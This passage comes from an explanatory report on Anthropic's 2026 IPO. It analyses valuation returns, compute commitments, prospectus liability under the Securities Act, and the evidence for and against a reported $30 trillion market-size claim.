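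The newsletter then calculated the ten-year return to an investor who bought at a $2 trillion valuation, assuming that after that first year Anthropic matched the best decade of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The investor would earn 2.2% to 4.5% a year if first-year revenue were $82 billion, less than the roughly 5% that US government bonds paid, and 11.4% to 13.9% if it were $193 billion. The returns differ by about 9 percentage points a year because revenue that starts 2.35 times higher and grows at the same rate is still 2.35 times higher after a decade.

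At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the buyer gains roughly another 3 percentage points a year. The low case would then return between 5% and 7.5% a year, so an investor would at least match the bonds, but with much more risk.

Cape Fear Advisors also measured how much of the price depends on future growth. On 26 October, Alphabet traded at 8.36 times its revenue and Meta at 6.66 times. At those multiples of its annualized third-quarter revenue, Anthropic would be worth about $450 billion to $570 billion. The rest of a $2 trillion price, 71% to 77%, is payment for future growth. At $1.5 trillion, the share is 62% to 69%. By the same measure, the share was 56% to 65% for Facebook in 2012, 91% to 92% for SpaceX, and near zero for Amazon in 1997.

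The comparison somewhat favors Anthropic, because Alphabet and Meta keep much more of each dollar of revenue as profit. If investors therefore valued Anthropic's present sales at a lower multiple, more of its price would depend on growth. Facebook's investors did very well after paying for growth in advance, but one success among a handful of famous companies isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

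### The compute commitments

Anthropic's revenue also has to cover its compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for computing capacity in future years. Published totals differ because the first version of the prospectus left the total blank, so readers had to add up individual contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which about 70%, or $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Bernstein and Cummings counted $795 billion and considered $516 billion of it broadly non-cancellable.

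The amended filing replaced these estimates with an official figure of about $895 billion. Almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure, and it includes short-term contracts and leases that haven't started. Bernstein and Cummings spread their total over ten years, but the payments in the amended filing run until 2045. According to Sacra, about $70 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and about $448 billion before 2031.

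Some people read these contracts as a sign of future revenue. 22V Research (2026) calculated in September that the contracts would raise Anthropic's computing capacity from 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to more than 30 by the end of the decade. The firm saw a path to much higher revenue from 2027, but it reached that view by "taking 'demand' as a given", when investors need to know what demand will be.

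The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic believes its revenue forecast for 2028. After the first year, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If computing continued to take 58% of revenue, as it did in the third quarter, that spending would correspond to revenue of about $200 billion a year, which is roughly in line with the forecast. The comparison is inexact because some of the money will buy chips that Anthropic will use for several years, and because the company may sign more contracts.

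Rolfes said in June that the third quarter would be the real test of Anthropic's costs, because the company would then be paying SpaceX full price for computing. Computing costs per dollar of revenue rose from 48 cents in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. Anthropic blames short-term contracts and says cheaper long-term capacity will replace them. If it is right, the long-term commitments will improve its margins as long as customers fill the new data centres.

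If customers don't, Anthropic will still owe most of the payments. In Cape Fear Advisors' low case, the $70 billion due in the first year would take 85% of revenue. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so it could survive that year even without the money from its IPO. But revenue in that case levels off at about $84 billion a year, while the payments rise to $116 billion. Anthropic would have to cancel what it could, resell capacity or find new investors.

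## How to check the claim against the prospectus and the share sale

The main reason to trust the S-1, which became public on 26 October 2026, over the August reports is that Anthropic, its directors and its banks are legally answerable for any market-size figure in the prospectus. Nobody is legally answerable when an unnamed person tells a reporter that Anthropic's market exceeds $30 trillion.

### Liability for what a prospectus contains

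Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement misstated an important fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and usually don't have to show that they read the document. Directors and banks can escape liability by proving that they checked the statement with reasonable care, but the company can't use that defence.

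If somebody bought Anthropic shares at the IPO price of $83 and the price fell to $60 after a false statement came to light, the buyer could claim $23 a share. For all the shares in the sale, which raised about $81 billion, the claims would come to more than $22 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. Somebody who paid $111.50 when trading opened could still claim only $23 a share, because the law measures the loss from the IPO price.

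A market-size estimate is partly an opinion, which makes it harder to challenge in court. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. Anthropic could state a $30 trillion market with fairly little legal risk if it believed the figure and disclosed its assumptions. The August reports included no assumptions, so even a reader who distrusts the figure would learn more from a prospectus that contained it.

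Companies can put enormous numbers in prospectuses despite the threat of lawsuits, as SpaceX did with its $28.5 trillion figure under the same rules. Investors have to sue within three years of the sale, which for Anthropic means by November 2029. If the $30 trillion depends on models that don't exist yet, that deadline could pass before anyone knows whether the estimate was reasonable.

The SEC doesn't vouch for the number either. Its staff read drafts and ask questions, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

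### What Anthropic could say before the sale

The Securities Act forbids a company from offering shares before it has filed a registration statement, and the SEC treats almost any publicity that raises interest in the shares as an offer. A confidential draft does not count as a filing, so Anthropic could say very little in public about its sale between June and late October. It issued its June announcement under Rule 135, which lets a company give basic facts about a planned sale, such as the type of shares and the likely timing, but does not cover estimates of market size.

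Large investors can hear much more. Since 2019, Rule 163B has let any company meet privately with big institutions, such as funds that own at least $100 million of securities, to find out whether they might buy. The company doesn't have to publish what it shows them, but SEC staff can ask for copies, and the SEC expects the material to be consistent with the registration statement.

A figure such as $30 trillion could therefore circulate among bankers and fund managers in August without any public document to support it. It could also change before the filing.

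A company that says too much in public may have to delay its IPO or take legal responsibility for the remarks. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders while Google was selling its shares. Google added the whole interview to its prospectus, which made the company liable for what the founders had said.

Once the S-1 is public, executives present the company to investors in a roadshow. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must either file any recording of the roadshow or make one version available to everyone. Readers can therefore also check Anthropic's recording for the $30 trillion figure, but companies usually take these recordings down after the sale.

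The law treats forecasts in an IPO more harshly than those of a listed company. Since 1995, listed companies have been able to defeat most private lawsuits over wrong forecasts if they labelled the forecasts clearly and gave meaningful warnings. Congress excluded IPOs from this protection. Courts still give some weight to specific warnings in a prospectus, but most companies avoid the risk by leaving out revenue forecasts.

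A total addressable market is easier to include in a prospectus than a revenue forecast because it doesn't commit the company to any level of sales. IPO investors therefore often get an official figure for the market but only rumours about expected revenue, even though the revenue forecast is far more useful for judging the price. Unnamed people disclosed Anthropic's forecast of about $200 billion in revenue for 2028.

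### The Zymergen case

A market estimate can help get a company into trouble with the SEC. The agency fined Zymergen in a case that covered both the company's billion-dollar market estimate and what it had led investors to expect about its sales. Zymergen had one product on the market, a transparent film called Hyaline for the screens of foldable phones and other devices. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings.

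The estimated market for a component like this is the number of devices sold, times the share that could use the film, times the price of the film in each. With invented numbers, 100 million devices with $10 of film in each make a $1 billion market. If the film suits only a tenth of those devices, the market is $100 million, even though the sales data and the film price are correct.

In August 2021, less than four months after its IPO, Zymergen announced that it expected no product revenue that year and very little in 2022. It also said that new data pointed to a smaller near-term market for foldable displays. Its shares fell by about three quarters in a day.

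Anthropic's reported figure is 30,000 times larger than Zymergen's, but the SEC did not object to Zymergen's figure because of its size alone. The weak assumption in a $30 trillion estimate would be the share of human work that AI can do. If Anthropic described the figure as the value of work that future models might do, the SEC would struggle to call it false. Describing it as the value of what customers could buy from Anthropic in 2026 would be much riskier.

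The penalty was less than 6% of what Zymergen raised in its IPO. The SEC can bring such a case for carelessness, without proving intent, but a fine of that size is a limited deterrent. Anthropic could be liable to its shareholders for far more.

### Whether the S-1 states a $30 trillion market

The available evidence is indirect. It doesn't confirm whether the S-1 or its November amendments state a total market size, and it doesn't rule out the $30 trillion figure.

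Some commentary suggests that the figure was at least not prominent. None of Mowshowitz's ten main points from the S-1 is about the size of the market, although a later part of his commentary is headed "How Much Is AI Worth?". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats a list of questions that The Information wanted the filing to answer, which covered profit, payments to partners, customers, governance and when insiders could sell, but not the market. By contrast, SpaceX's $28.5 trillion figure made news as soon as its filing appeared.

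This is weak evidence, because reporters had already covered Anthropic's figure in August and had a new $80.7 billion net loss to explain. Parekh counts 335 pages in the filing, 94 of them on risks. Headlines could easily omit a market estimate from the middle of such a long document.

Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that the technology analyst Ben Bajarin pointed to 300 million businesses outside China that spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. The figure excludes China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude, so Bajarin may have taken it from the filing, but Fried does not say where it came from. If it is Anthropic's own estimate, the company based part of its market estimate on software spending, and that part is only about a twentieth of the $30 trillion.

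Anyone can settle the question by searching the documents on EDGAR, the SEC's free online database, for "addressable", "market opportunity" and "trillion". There are several different versions of the documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft | Nothing public at the time |
| 26 October | S-1 | Accounts to the end of June, but no price or number of shares |
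| 2 November | First amendment | Third-quarter results and total compute commitments |
| 10 November | Second amendment | 825 million shares at $70 to $78 |
| 18 November | Final prospectus | The price of $83 |

The final prospectus matters most because it accompanied the sale. Cape Fear Advisors thought the October version read "like a first draft", with even the date missing from the table of contractual obligations. The October version's cover carried a warning that the information was incomplete and might change.

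Readers can also check the earlier drafts, because the SEC lets companies submit drafts confidentially only if they publish them, along with the S-1, at least 15 days before the roadshow. Anthropic filed its price range exactly 15 days after the S-1. If a summer draft contains the $30 trillion figure and the final prospectus does not, the August report was probably right and somebody later removed the figure.

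The reason might be in the SEC's letters to Anthropic, because SEC staff often ask companies to support their market estimates. The SEC publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after it clears a registration statement, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

If no version contains a total, that would mean only that Anthropic never accepted legal responsibility for the $30 trillion claim, not that it thought the figure was wrong. No rule requires a company to estimate its market. Lawyers may have advised against a number that was sure to attract ridicule, or the bankers may have decided that investors didn't need it.

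### What customers' spending adds

Even without an official market size, Anthropic's filing contains evidence of how much of the world's work Anthropic was being paid to do. Fried reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, paid Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of those customers' total expenses. At that rate, a company with costs of $20 billion a year would pay it less than $20 million.

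Bajarin's comment on the filing was "We are so early". The percentage is low because present sales are small compared with a very large market. That leaves a great deal of room for growth, but the percentage would be just as low if these customers never wanted much more, so it isn't evidence that the company can grow that much.

Individual users' spending is more informative. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, reports from the filing that corporate users who don't use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, spend less than $75 a month, while the top 5% of users, who do use it, spend about $1,500.

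If the $30 trillion is half of the world's pay, as in the reconstruction from wages, AI companies would have to collect about $50,000 a year for the work of an employee who costs a company $100,000 a year. The heaviest users spend $18,000, more than a third of that amount. Those who don't use Claude Code spend less than $900, under 2% of it.

On this evidence, Anthropic had found a large market in programming by the autumn of 2026 but hardly any of the market for other office work. Armstrong writes that Anthropic is "mostly in the Claude Code business", even though it opens the S-1 with its ambitions for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can). The comparison is harsh on Anthropic in one respect, because programmers were the first to get a product that could work for hours without help, and accountants or lawyers may spend similarly a few years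 later.

Anthropic also states that each new model reduces the cost of a task by 25% to 45%. If Anthropic passes on the whole saving, customers must buy 33% to 82% more tasks for spending to stay level. Customers increased their purchases by much more than that after Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models in November 2025, and quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%.

Armstrong takes this as an example of cheaper AI increasing total spending. But Anthropic introduced a better model and the lower price at the same time, so some customers would have bought more anyway. The episode supports the hope that demand grows quickly as prices fall, but we can't tell from it how much of the growth came from the lower price.

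Customers also abandon old models quickly. Models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. However large the market is, Anthropic has to keep releasing new products to hold its share, which is a reason for investors to pay less for each dollar of current sales.

### The October presentation and the doubts about $2 trillion

Anthropic presumably relied on Rule 163B to show large investors its third-quarter results in October, 12 days before it published the S-1. The revenue it gave them was slightly below the figure in the amended filing. It also gave them an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites, while the amended filing implied about 15%.

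Both numbers were higher in the filing than in the presentation. The company may have been cautious, or it may have defined the margin differently in October. The leaked revenue figure was nearly right, but the leaked adjusted profit was about 25% too low. It is also much easier to preview the results of a quarter that has already ended than to estimate the size of a market that doesn't exist yet.

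The presentation lowered expectations, and according to Parekh, some investors afterwards discussed valuations of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion. Anthropic's implied value in prediction markets, where people bet on future events, fell by only about 4%. Mowshowitz attributes the small drop to traders already knowing that the company had been having difficulties.

The main worry was the slowdown in growth. Mowshowitz blames an unpopular run of Claude Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Armstrong also cites competition from models that anyone can download, and Anthropic's decision in August and September to cut off customers who had broken its rules. He thinks a buyer at $2 trillion has to believe Anthropic can keep making better models than everyone else more or less forever.

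Some of the doubts had little to do with Anthropic. Almazora (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* that bond yields were at their highest in a decade, which made investors wary of AI companies building with borrowed money. Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, said that investors "were not questioning valuations the same way a few months ago."

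Fried reports that the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz gave two arguments against a very high price: Anthropic had huge computing commitments, and it had no guarantee that customers would stay loyal. Control was another possible concern. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes The Register's summary of the voting arrangements, under which the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters and a separate trust appoints most of the board.

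An investor could accept the August figure of $30 trillion and still raise any of these objections to a $2 trillion valuation: rivals might take the sales, computing costs might use up the profit, or government bonds might have become more attractive.

### The price and the valuation

Anthropic sold its shares on 18 November at $83, above the range of $70 to $78 that it had set eight days earlier. The sale raised about $81 billion, which at $83 a share is roughly 976 million shares, 18% more than the 825 million in the second amendment. The banks had an option to sell extra shares, which may account for much of the difference. The shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day and opened at $111.50.

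Most reports put the valuation at the IPO price near $1.5 trillion. The filing gives no valuation, and the figure depends on which shares one counts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) uses the second amendment's count of 13.1 billion shares outstanding after the sale. Employees' options and stock awards would bring the total to 15.9 billion. The press valuations imply about 18 billion shares.

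| Shares counted | Value at $78 | Value at $83 | Value at $111.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the sale (13.1 billion) | $1.02 trillion | $1.09 trillion | $1.46 trillion |
| With options and stock awards (15.9 billion) | $1.24 trillion | $1.32 trillion | $1.78 trillion |
| Implied by press valuations (18 billion) | $1.40 trillion | $1.49 trillion | $2.01 trillion |

The larger share counts are usually better for judging the price, because employees will own part of the company once they receive their shares. But the press valuations imply about two billion more shares than the filing's figures account for. Amazon and Google have agreed to invest up to $60 billion more, according to Almazora. At $83 a share, the full amount would account for only about a third of those shares.

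The share count used can change an investor's decision. Damodaran's estimate of $1.48 trillion almost exactly matches the company's value at the IPO price using the press's share count, but with a count of 15.9 billion, it makes the shares look about 11% too cheap. Anyone comparing a valuation with the share price should first check that both are based on the same number of shares.

### Why the price cannot settle the size of the market

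The successful share sale doesn't show whether the market is worth $30 trillion, because investors can agree on a price while disagreeing about the size of the market. With a 10% yearly return and the same profit assumptions as in the SpaceX comparison, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires about $620 billion of revenue in ten years. That could be a small share of a $30 trillion market or a large share of a much smaller one.

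The sale also involved only a small part of the company, between 5% and 8% depending on the count. Anthropic needed buyers for about 976 million shares, and those buyers were probably more optimistic than the average investor, since people who thought the shares were worth $40 didn't order any.

The jump from $83 to $111.50 is even weaker evidence, because the price rose by 34% overnight while the amount of work that AI could do stayed the same. Banks often set IPO prices below what the market will pay. Jay Ritter, an economist who tracks American IPOs, finds that shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average by the end of their first day. At the opening price, the shares sold were worth about $28 billion more than their buyers had paid.

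A valuation below $2 trillion doesn't refute the market-size claim either, because the valuation also depends on the return investors want. Suppose they expect Anthropic to be worth $5.2 trillion in ten years. If they want 10% a year, they will pay $2 trillion today. If they want 13.2%, because bonds pay more or the business looks riskier, they will pay $1.5 trillion. The expected size of the company and its market is the same in both cases.

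The IPO price would be evidence that investors believed in a $30 trillion market only if it were too high for any smaller market to support. It is far below that level, since $620 billion is less than an eighth of the $5 trillion in yearly AI revenue that, by Damodaran's estimate, investors were already counting on in August. Even a price that high would show only what investors believed, and they could be wrong.

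The company's later reports will be better evidence. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish its results every quarter, and it now has the legal protection for forecasts that it lacked during the IPO. If corporate users who don't write code start spending several hundred dollars a month instead of less than $75, the case that the market includes most office work will be much stronger, regardless of the share price.
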